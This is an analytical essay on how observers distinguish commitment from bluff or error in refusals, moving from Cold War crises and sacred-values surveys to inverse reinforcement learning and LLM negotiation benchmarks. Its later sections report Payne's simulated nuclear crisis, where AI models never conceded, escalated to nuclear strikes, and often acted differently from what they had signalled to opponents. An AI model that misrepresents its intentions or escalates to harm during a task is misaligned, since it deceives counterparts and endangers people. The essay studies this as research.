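| Change in the leader's perceived approval after an empty threat | −27.1 points | −30.0 points |
| Change in the share who expected an attack after the threat | +21.8 points | +23.7 points |

Across democracies and dictatorships, an empty threat lowered the leader's perceived approval by 28.6 points. The difference between the two kinds of country was not statistically significant on either measure. With only about 350 people in each group, the data are roughly consistent with a penalty 7 points larger in democracies or 13 points larger in dictatorships, so they don't show that the two are equal. But they count against the idea that Americans see a much larger penalty in democracies. Experiments in China and Russia, which Takei and colleagues cite, also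 suggest that people there disapprove of leaders who back down.

The respondents may have thought that Country A's people would punish their leader for making the threat, for backing down from it, or for misjudging the United States. Takei and colleagues didn't try to separate these reasons, since they only wanted to know whether people expected a penalty. But only a penalty for backing down would commit the leader to carrying out the threat. The second row of the table is also hard to interpret, because a threat both shows what a country wants and puts its leader under pressure at home.

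Khrushchev seems to have understood much less in 1962 than these respondents did. Well before Kennedy's September warning, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Khrushchev that putting missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion" in the United States, but Khrushchev went ahead. He expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any evidence of the missiles until after the congressional elections in November. He later demanded publicly that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of those in Cuba. According to one of his assistants, it occurred to nobody that making the demand public would make things harder for Kennedy.

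Slantchev objects that Trachtenberg treats evidence of this kind unevenly. Trachtenberg discounts Gromyko's warning because Khrushchev ignored it, but for the crisis of 1878 he relies on a single Russian ambassador, who advised his government not to let warlike British opinion provoke it. Gromyko's warning shows that a senior Soviet official was thinking about American voters, but he gave it before Kennedy had made his threat, so it was about how Americans would react to the missiles, not to a broken promise.

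Takei and colleagues described a short, simple crisis to people and then asked them directly what another country's public would think. Khrushchev had to think of that question himself while also worrying about Berlin, missiles and his own colleagues, and he consulted no experts on the United States.

Other research suggests that results from a sample of the public may not apply to governments. Keren Yarhi-Milo has found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. But when Joshua Kertzer and colleagues compared Americans with members of Israel's parliament, the two groups largely agreed about what makes a country look resolved. Takei and colleagues add that studies of officials are usually too small to detect modest effects, and that public opinion can influence what officials think.

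Other leaders did watch their opponents' voters. During the Suez crisis, Nasser saw film of a huge antiwar rally in London and dropped his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. He took the rally as a sign that Britain might not fight for long, so public opinion made Eden's threat less believable. Nasser wanted to know whether the British supported a war, not whether they would punish Eden for breaking a promise.

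### Whether public threats win disputes

Many researchers have tested the theory by asking whether democracies win more disputes, on the assumption that voters can punish a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can. Several early studies found that democracies do win more. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reexamined the data behind this result, which came from general lists of disputes and crises, and found that a large share of the cases contained no threat of the kind the theory is about. Some researchers had also counted a threat as successful if the target didn't respond with military action. A target can ignore a demand without using force, so this measure can count a failed threat as a success.

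Downes and Sechser used Sechser's list of explicit compellent threats, which records whether the target complied, and found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other governments.

The selection problem arises here too. If a democracy's audience costs are known to be high, opponents may give way before it has to make a threat, leaving only the harder cases on the list. The list also omits deterrent threats, which may work better. During the hostage crisis, Carter warned Iran of extremely grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and sent a large fleet to the region. Iran's leaders toned down their talk of trials but did not meet his demand to release the hostages.

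Downes and Sechser's result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim about democracies than against audience costs in general, and Fearon's model doesn't depend on that claim. Slantchev argues that a free and unbiased press may matter more than elections, because voters can't punish a broken threat that nobody reports.

Even when democracies win, voters' dislike of broken threats may not be the reason. Schultz found that democratic leaders rarely make binding threats unless the opposition party agrees with the policy, so the target may give in because it faces a united country. In 1994, Haiti's military rulers agreed to leave after President Clinton threatened to invade, although only 31% of Americans supported an intervention. The rulers had good reason to fear the American forces offshore, but little reason to think that voters would punish Clinton for calling off the invasion.

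It can also be hard to establish that a threat worked at all. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946 after the United States protested publicly, and Trachtenberg treats this as a success for American threats. But Slantchev cites Soviet documents showing that Moscow decided to leave before the public confrontation at the United Nations, because Iran had agreed to an oil deal.

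### When a leader says the public will not allow it

During the border dispute that led to war with China in 1962, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he agreed to swap territory. Leaders often say this kind of thing to the other side, and they can easily say it whether or not they mean it. Nehru's remark deserves a little more weight because he made it in private, to someone he wasn't bargaining with.

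Slantchev thinks public opinion really did constrain Nehru. Nehru had kept the talks with China secret for years, and when the opposition forced him to publish the letters, the outcry left him no room for concessions. Snyder and Borghard doubt this, because Nehru dominated Indian politics and had taken a hard line all along. By the time he sent troops forward into the disputed area, public interest in the border had died down. They also point out that Indians opposed concessions because they thought China was the aggressor and expected India to win, not because they wanted Nehru to keep his word.

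When a leader has publicly refused to concede, the most useful evidence is what the public thought of the concession before he committed himself. If most people already opposed it, he is probably right that accepting would hurt him, whether or not he has made a threat. If most people would welcome it, as the British welcomed the cease-fire in 1956, a fierce speech is weak evidence that accepting would hurt him.

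To show that his own words have bound him, a leader needs to have said publicly exactly what he would do and when. He also needs rivals or a free press to remind people of it, and no good excuse for changing his mind. A general warning of serious consequences is not specific enough. Evidence that he leads a democracy, or that voters in general dislike empty threats, adds little.

A leader's reaction to a private offer can also show whether the public is his reason for refusing. Kennedy would not openly trade the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, but he secretly promised to remove the missiles in Turkey. This showed that he objected to the publicity rather than the terms, although he was mainly worried about what America's allies would think. If a leader turns down terms that he could keep secret or explain away, the public may not be his main reason for refusing, or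 he may think that the secret would come out.

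## Telling commitment from bluff, error and other causes

A private offer can show whether a leader is refusing because of his public, but there are many other possible reasons. When the owner of the firm turns down a claimant who wants 10, although a trial would cost him 30, an outsider sees only that he said no. At least seven explanations fit:

- Commitment: a contract, a reputation, a temper or a guild would make settling cost him 25 more.
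- A better outside option: his lawyers are on salary, so a trial costs him only another 5.
- A bluff: he will pay on the morning of the trial.
- A misunderstanding: he thinks the claimant wants 10 every month.
- Sunk-cost reasoning: he has already spent 12 on the case and doesn't want to have wasted it, although the money is gone either way.
- Spite: he enjoys watching the claimant lose money.
- A value he won't trade: he believes that paying would be a lie about what his firm did, and no saving makes up for that.

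The owner with salaried lawyers isn't giving anything up, and he looks stubborn only to someone who has the wrong figure for his costs.

### Four ways to probe a refusal

The explanations differ on what would end the refusal, so an observer can watch what happens when the consequences of refusing get worse, when the talks move to private, when someone rewords the offer without changing its terms, or when the other side adds a believable promise to make no further demands.

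| Reason for refusing | Refusing costs more | Talks go private | Offer reworded | Assurance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Holds until fighting costs more than the demand plus the penalty for conceding | Softens if the penalty comes from onlookers | Softens if the new wording falls outside the pledge | Softens if he feared more demands from the same party |
| Better outside option | Concedes once the alternative is worse than the offer | No change | No change | Little change |
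| Bluff | Concedes early | Concedes more easily, since fewer people see it | Uses it as an excuse to concede | Uses it as an excuse to concede |
| Misunderstanding | Hard to predict | Softens if he can ask questions | Concedes once the terms are clear | Concedes if he had expected a series of demands |
| Sunk-cost reasoning | Hardens as the money already spent mounts up | Softens if he was also saving face | Softens if the deal seems to recover what he spent | No change |
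| Spite | Concedes when the pleasure is no longer worth the price | No change | No change | No change |
| A value he won't trade | Little change | Little change | Softens if the new wording honors the value | Little change, or hardens if it looks like a bribe |

These predictions follow from what each refuser wants, and researchers have measured only some of them. The first column is the most useful for catching a bluff. An owner whose contract adds 25 to the price of settling will fight as long as a trial costs less than 35. A bluffer would rather settle if a trial costs more than 10. But he can keep refusing until the bills arrive, so his refusal is weak evidence of commitment until he has to start paying.

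Spite is easier to detect by changing how much the refusal hurts the other side. If an insurer covers all of the claimant's expenses, a spiteful owner has no reason to keep fighting. In Buskens and colleagues' version of the impunity game, most people who had been rejecting unfair offers took the money once rejecting no longer hurt the proposer. But this test doesn't separate spite from a commitment to punish unfairness, because both depend on hurting the other side.

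A probe can also change what it is meant to measure. Americans who read that China had shot down a plane became more willing to fight, so a state that increases the penalty for refusing may create the resolve it was trying to detect. A bluffer who knows observers are watching his reaction to new wording can also reject it.

### When money hardens a refusal

Psychologists have tried some of these probes on people in a real conflict. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question, and some also said that no benefit to their people, however large, could justify it. Ginges and colleagues call this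 second group moral absolutists, for whom the issue is a sacred value. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. Two of the experiments used these terms:

| | Settlers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
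| With an added benefit | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up any claim to a right of return | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants who opposed the compromise but didn't treat the issue as sacred reacted as a bargaining model would predict. The added benefit made them less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

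The symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reactions. The odds of intense anger or disgust fell by about half among students. The odds of strongly supporting a violent response fell by three quarters among settlers, and the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half among refugees. The settlers' basic deal already had Israel taking in no refugees, so the Palestinians' renunciation of the right of return added little in practice.

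In two of the experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the other side's violence, rather than money. Someone who refused because he feared further attacks should have welcomed this if he believed it, but the absolutists became more opposed to the deal. The symbolic concessions didn't make participants noticeably more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so they seem to have worked as recognition rather than as assurance.

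The results count against bluffing, because people holding out for a better price should become less hostile as the price rises. They are weaker evidence that the cause is a sacred value rather than honor, since an offer of money for Jerusalem is also an insult. The deals were also hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured outrage rather than refusal of a real agreement.

Interviews with people close to the two leaderships support the same conclusion. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologized for 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that once Hamas had recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state, "then we can deal". But either statement could also have been an opening position, meant to win a concession without giving anything in return.

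The anthropologist Scott Atran reports in a summary published by the Library of Social Science (2018) that offers of material benefits also backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes him as finding this even for issues that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on surveys of three publics in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and interviews with leaders, and suggests ways to overcome such resistance by changing how a deal presents the values at stake. So when new wording ends a refusal, the refuser may have understood the old wording and objected to it.

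Holding a value sacred protects a person much as a commitment does, because an adversary who learns that bribes backfire will stop offering them. But the person doesn't refuse in order to get that protection, and he would still refuse if he had no strategic reason to.

### How a standard model misreads a commitment

Computer scientists work on a similar problem under the name of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. Their usual starting point is that people are noisily rational (or "Boltzmann-rational"): they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. For a choice between refusing and accepting,

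odds of refusing = e^(β × (value of refusing − value of accepting)).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. Someone with a β of zero chooses at random, while a high β means they almost always choose the best option and a negative β means they usually choose the worse one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this model of choice as the standard one for training AI systems on human feedback, where people compare pairs of outputs and developers infer a reward function from their choices.

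Suppose someone turns down a gain of 10 in eight cases out of ten. An observer who counts only present payoffs values refusing at 10 less than accepting. The odds of refusing are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β = 1.386 / −10 = −0.139. The observer would conclude from the negative β that the person chooses worse than at random.

Now suppose that each refusal also brings protection worth 15 against future demands. Refusing is then worth 5 more than accepting, and β = 1.386 / 5 = 0.277. The same behavior now fits a fairly sensible person who mistakenly accepts one time in five.

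The two readings fit the record equally well and disagree about almost everything else:

| | Chance of refusing if β = −0.139 and only money counts | Chance of refusing if β = 0.277 and refusing protects 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original offer of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Offer raised to 20 | 94% | 20% |
| Offer of 10, secret and certain to be the last | 80% | 6% |

An observer who has only the first row can't tell how much the protection is worth, because the row fits both a protection of 11 with a β of 1.386 and a protection of 30 with a β of 0.069. Seeing how often the person refuses a different offer solves this, as long as the noisy-rational model is otherwise right and the protection stays the same. If they refuse 80% of offers of 10 and 20% of offers of 20, the protection must be worth 15.

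Many versions of the model don't allow a negative β, so the observer has to settle for β = 0 and conclude that the person refuses at random. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) explains that the noisy-rational assumption gives reliable answers only for people who choose their best option most often. Someone committed to refusing does choose his best option most often, but an observer who has left out the future is wrong about which option that is.

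The observer might also be wrong about which options were open. If the firm's contract forbids settling, or an insurer won't let the owner pay, he couldn't have accepted. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error and finds that some versions badly distort the inference while others do no harm.

Mistakes about the refuser's patience are especially dangerous because the protection arrives over time. Suppose refusing saves 5 in every later period, and the refuser values each period at 75% of the one before. The protection is then worth 15. An observer who assumes 65% instead values it at about 9.3, less than the 10 on offer, and again concludes that the refusal is a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error about how someone discounts the future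 can, in the worst case, make the inferred preferences almost unrelated to the real ones, but that using the wrong positive value of β does not distort the inferred ranking of outcomes.

That theorem concerns what an observer can guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate's longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites tests by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

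One possible repair is to let β vary with the situation, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes, so that choices made under a known bias count for less. This would help with misunderstandings, but it could backfire with an angry refuser, because an observer who discounts angry choices would ignore the very anger that makes the refusal credible.

### A model that can recognize self-binding

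*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that can explain a person's choices by a simple kind of commitment. For example, Beth wants to eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a donut shop, so she takes a longer one because she knows she would give in once she was close to the donuts. To an observer who assumes she has no such weakness, the detour would look like a random mistake. The model also allows for the possibility that she is avoiding temptation, or that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

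In another example, a person goes to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without temptation implies that they prefer donuts and went to the café by accident. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café.

Human judges reasoned in a similar way. A group of 120 people first saw the walker choose the café twice, then read about such walks. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation.

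The model could find self-binding only because the researchers had put it on the list. Beth also had no opponent, so she had no reason to mislead anyone about why she took the long way round.

### What behavior alone cannot show

The drawback of adding explanations to the list is that an observer then has more ways to explain the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show the extent of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer can see the actions but not the reward function or the planner.

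Their first theorem is that any behavior is compatible with any wants. The proof is short: for whatever wants one has in mind, pick the planner that produces the observed behavior regardless. Someone who keeps refusing a gain of 10 could therefore be any of these people:

- someone who wants money and protection, and plans well
- someone who wants only money, and plans badly
- someone who wants to lose money, and plans well
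- someone who wants nothing at all, and follows a rule that says to refuse.

Further observation doesn't settle this, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including how they would respond to higher costs, private talks, new wording and assurances.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific way to resolve this kind of ambiguity, doesn't work here. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and follows a rule is nearly as simple to describe as the behavior itself. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the person wants exactly the opposite and reliably chooses what is worst by their own standards. The reversed version is about as simple as the original because it adds only two minus signs, one to what the person wants and one to how they choose.

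They also claim that the explanation most people would find reasonable is much more complicated than these odd ones. Their argument for this is informal, and points, for example, to the difficulty of saying exactly how strong each human bias is. One could reply that human behavior is complicated too, so the reasonable explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it, but that reply does not rule out the mirror-image explanation.

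Without further assumptions, an assistant that tries to give a person what they want can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst it could cause.

Yet people judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational that don't come from observation. One such assumption, that people prefer more money to less if nothing else changes, rules out the possibility that someone wants to lose money. The observer can then make a secret, final offer to help distinguish someone who wants protection from someone who plans badly.

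How much the cause of a refusal matters depends on the observer's purpose. A claimant deciding whether to sue only needs to predict whether the owner will fight, so any explanation that predicts this well is enough. The owner's advisor needs to know whether the refusal is a mistake, which accurate predictions of the owner's behavior can't establish.

An agent could instead ask the other party whether he is committed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from a person's demonstrations, some of which may underemphasize things the person cares about. The robot then states the preferences it has inferred in plain language so that the person can correct them. This approach suits an advisor whose client wants to be understood, but a bluffing opponent would say that he is committed.

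A refuser may also still be learning what is good for him. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they do about as well as the best fixed strategy. Without stronger assumptions, an observer can learn which action this person prefers in each situation, but not how much they prefer it. If the refuser gradually settles on refusing, that suggests refusing suits him, but an observer still can't tell what offer would change his mind.

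### Updating on repeated refusals

Once an observer has accepted some assumptions, Bayes' rule shows how far each refusal should change their mind. Suppose they start by giving commitment a probability of 0.2, error 0.3 and bluff 0.5. A committed person refuses any given offer with probability 0.95, a mistaken one with probability 0.5 and a bluffer with probability 0.6. For three refusals in a row, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a refusal three times, then divides by the total:

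- Commitment: 0.2 × 0.95³ = 0.171
- Error: 0.3 × 0.5³ = 0.038
- Bluff: 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108

The total is 0.317, which gives probabilities of about 0.54 for commitment, 0.12 for error and 0.34 for bluff. Commitment has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely, but its probability is only slightly above one half.

The answer depends heavily on where the observer started:

| Starting probabilities (commitment, error, bluff) | After three refusals |
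|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.30, 0.65 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.64 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.34, 0.15, 0.51 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.12, 0.34 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.06, 0.19 |

If a committed opponent refuses with probability 0.95 and a bluffer with probability 0.6, each refusal multiplies the odds of commitment against bluff by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Someone who thinks committed opponents are rare therefore needs to see many refusals before concluding that this one is probably committed. Two observers with different initial beliefs can watch the same three refusals and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error.

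The calculation also treats the three refusals as independent, which usually overstates the evidence for commitment. A bluffer who has refused once has a reason to stay consistent, and someone who has misread the offer once will probably misread it again. Suppose that after a first refusal, the bluffer repeats it with probability 0.9 and the mistaken person with probability 0.95. After three refusals, the probability of commitment is then only 0.31, and bluff is the most likely explanation at 0.44.

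A different kind of evidence tells an observer more than further repetition. Suppose the observer puts the probability of commitment at 0.54, and the next refusal would be so damaging to the person that only one bluffer in five would go through with it, while the chances of refusal under the other explanations stay the same. If the person still refuses, the probability of commitment rises to 0.80. Two more ordinary refusals would raise it only to 0.76, even if they were independent.

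Repeated refusals can't distinguish commitment from another cause that produces refusals at the same rate. Suppose the observer adds a better outside option with a starting probability of 0.2, scales down the other three explanations to make room, and assumes that someone with a better option also refuses 95% of the time. After three refusals, the outside option is the most likely explanation at 0.40, and commitment is at 0.32. Their ratio is the same as at the start, and more refusals won't change it. To tell them apart, the observer has to investigate the refuser's alternatives, for example by finding out whether the owner's lawyers are on salary.

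### What people look at when they judge resolve

Observers need some basis for their starting probabilities. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo studied the cues that people rely on. In their conjoint experiment, American respondents read about pairs of countries in a dispute and judged which was more likely to stand firm. The descriptions randomly varied many features at once so that the researchers could compare how much each one mattered. These features included each country's military strength, stake in the dispute, past conduct, type of government and actions to signal its intentions.

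Kertzer and colleagues' respondents relied heavily on strength, stakes, signals and past conduct, and the researchers call them "intuitive deterrence theorists". Their reliance on past conduct fits the view that backing down harms a state's reputation, at least among the public.

They also judged democracies to be less resolved than autocracies. If people believed that voters hold democratic leaders to their threats, we would expect the opposite. If an observer cut the starting probability of commitment from 0.2 to 0.1 because the refuser was a democracy, and moved the difference to bluff, the probability of commitment after the same three refusals would be 0.34 instead of 0.54. Downes and Sechser's finding that democracies' threats succeed about as often as other governments' does not support such a large adjustment.

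The experiment measured which cues people use, but it can't show that those cues are accurate. Participants were asked who would stand firm but not why, so their answers don't distinguish a country that was always willing to fight from one that became committed by making a threat.

People may also be too quick to assume that others have good reasons. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o and other models, all since superseded, with records of human decisions. The models expected people to choose more rationally than they do. The models' inferences from other people's choices closely matched those of human judges, who tend to make the same assumption. In the Bayesian example, an observer with this habit might start with a probability of 0.1 for error instead of 0.3, and add the difference to commitment. After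 three refusals, that observer would be 74% sure of facing a commitment.

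## How current AI systems handle refusals

Companies have begun to let language models bargain for them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. These agents must decide when to refuse and how to respond when the other side refuses. Most of the evidence on how they do this comes from experiments in which models face each other or a simulated opponent. The models never conceded anything in a simulated nuclear crisis, but most of them nearly always reached a deal in business negotiations.

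### A simulated crisis in which nobody conceded

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. All three companies have since released newer models.

On every turn, both sides went through three steps without seeing the other's current move:

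1. The model assessed the situation, including whether its opponent meant what it announced.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would really do (the action). The two could differ.

The models could choose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from formal protests to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale, but the models saw only descriptions of them.

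No model chose any of the eight actions that gave ground. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 45 of about 650 actions (7%). When models de-escalated, they attacked less fiercely but made no concessions.

Some of AI models' written reasoning resembles the chain-store game. In a game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. But the game had only two states, and no later rival would learn from the result. The concern about onlookers came from the scenario, in which both players had read that a retreat by the established power would set off challenges around the world. Claude's refusal fit this premise, so it doesn't show that the model would defend a reputation without such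 a prompt.

### What the threats achieved

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27%). Opponents also de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings as well as strikes. After the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

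Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. However, the 73% of threats that failed include cases in which the opponent carried on as before. The 27% success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Threats helped if opponents did so 10% of the time, but backfired if it was 40%.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the overall figure mostly reflects its behavior, and it often threatened more than it carried out. Claude made 34 threats and followed through more often, but its success rate was 29%. With so few threats, one more success would have raised that rate by three points, so we can't tell from this comparison whether following through makes a threat more effective.

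### How the models judged each other

The models rated each opponent's credibility in two ways. They based the rating of immediate credibility on whether the opponent's recent actions had matched its signals, and the rating of resolve on whether it followed through on its stated aims.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
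| Immediate credibility rated high | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Immediate credibility rated absent | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Resolve rated high | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Resolve rated absent | 3% | 5% | 20% |

Opponents' ratings of Claude's credibility follow its overall record quite well, but they don't reflect an important change in its behavior as the stakes rose. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low. It did more than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels of escalation and 60% of the time at the highest levels. Its opponents seldom rated it as not credible, even though they could see its recent signals and actions side by side.

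They made a worse mistake about GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently in games with a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Average action on Payne's scale | 78 | 200 |
| Resolve rated high | 43% | 67% |

In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat and that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings in the same way in two games. In both, however, a random accident that Payne had built into the simulation made GPT-5.2's last move more extreme than the one it chose.

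In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini treated earlier restraint as a lasting trait. Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model is a reason for more caution, because in it an ordinary chain fights early rivals and gives in to the last one. GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction, holding back while it had time and escalating when it was about to lose for good. In both cases, early conduct is a poor guide to the final round. Payne can't be sure that the deadline itself caused GPT-5.2's change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, some about national survival.

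High credibility didn't determine whether a crisis would escalate either. Two copies of Claude, each credible to the other, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, just as credible but each with a record of restraint, played for 40 turns without going beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. These are single games, but they illustrate why an observer has to ask what a party is credibly committed to doing.

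### Whether the game favored refusal

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Territory decided almost every game, and a large enough lead ended it immediately. War wore down both armies, but players got no reward for avoiding it. A concession couldn't secure a lasting settlement, so it didn't help a model win.

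The scenarios also discouraged restraint. In one, the leader read that allies would reconsider their security commitments if he backed down or looked weak. In another, the leader read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published online, adds an objection to the simulation's use of accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. The critique also argues that the game's design linked aggression to winning.

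The accidents can't explain why nobody conceded, because they affected only models that were already taking nuclear-level actions. They may have made threats succeed less often, since an opponent who saw an accident couldn't tell that it wasn't deliberate.

The scoring explains more, but probably not everything. On Payne's scale, a full conventional assault counts as 80, a return to pre-crisis positions as 0 and a symbolic concession as −5. Against an opponent who launches an assault, returning to pre-crisis positions leaves a gap of 80 and a symbolic concession leaves a gap of 85, only about 6% larger. If the models had been playing only for territory, they might have made a few symbolic concessions among the 45 times they pulled back, but they made none. GPT-5.2 also kept showing restraint in open-ended games it was losing, so it wasn't playing only for territory.

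Payne suggests that training may have left models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The scenarios' warnings about looking weak could also explain the refusals. A simulation that sometimes rewarded concessions could help distinguish these explanations.

### When refusing is the right answer

Price negotiations offer a clearer test, because researchers can set each side's price limit and so know which refusals are correct. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a model buys or sells one item over several rounds of offers. Its opponent is a computer program with a secret limit, a degree of urgency and an aggressive, neutral or conciliatory stance. A separate language model puts the program's decisions into words but doesn't influence them.

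Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models the same 1,800 negotiations. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so no price could suit both. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so once in 600 attempts. Current models can evidently stick to a clear limit in a single negotiation.

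When a deal was possible, twelve of the models reached one at least 95% of the time. On average they captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, which failed to reach a deal in almost half of these cases.

GPT-4o-mini turned down good offers and took bad ones, which looks much more like error than commitment. If it had been holding out strategically, it should have done well in the deals it made, but it got only 36% of the gain in those deals, while the other models got between 52% and 72%. In a further test with business costs, it walked away from 66% of negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it accepted.

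Zhang and colleagues identify five bargaining styles. Some models open with an extreme price and hold to it, some open with an extreme price and then concede, and some stay near the middle. The other two styles are "accepter" and "refuser". No model changed style when facing a different type of opponent, so an AI agent's refusal may reflect its owner's choice of model more than the offer.

Bargaining hard is also different from keeping to one's own limit. The model GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible, but when none was, it sometimes offered prices beyond its own limit. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly in ordinary bargaining but still kept to its limit.

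### Learning from an opponent's refusals

Zhang and colleagues tested models against six types of simulated opponent, which differed in how much their prices responded to the model's behavior and how much their language revealed. Most models did worst against a hardball type that used pressuring language.

Every model earned less when the opponent's messages gave real clues to the opponent's stance than when they gave none. The losses were small, about 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to models conceding too much in response to friendly words and bargaining badly under pressure.

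The models also estimated the opponent's limit, urgency and stance after each round. The leading models' estimates were no better after ten rounds than at the start, and some got worse, although a good observer should learn something from every offer and refusal. Their largest errors were about the opponent's stance, which an observer needs to know to tell a hard bargainer from one near its limit.

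To test whether better beliefs would help, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct probabilities, calculated by Bayes' rule. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap between its results and a near-optimal computer strategy's. When they revealed the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance, the gap disappeared. Gaining so little from accurate probabilities is a serious weakness for judging refusals, because a real negotiator has to work with probabilities.

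### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. Some negotiators received direct information about the other side. The researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Both are older models.

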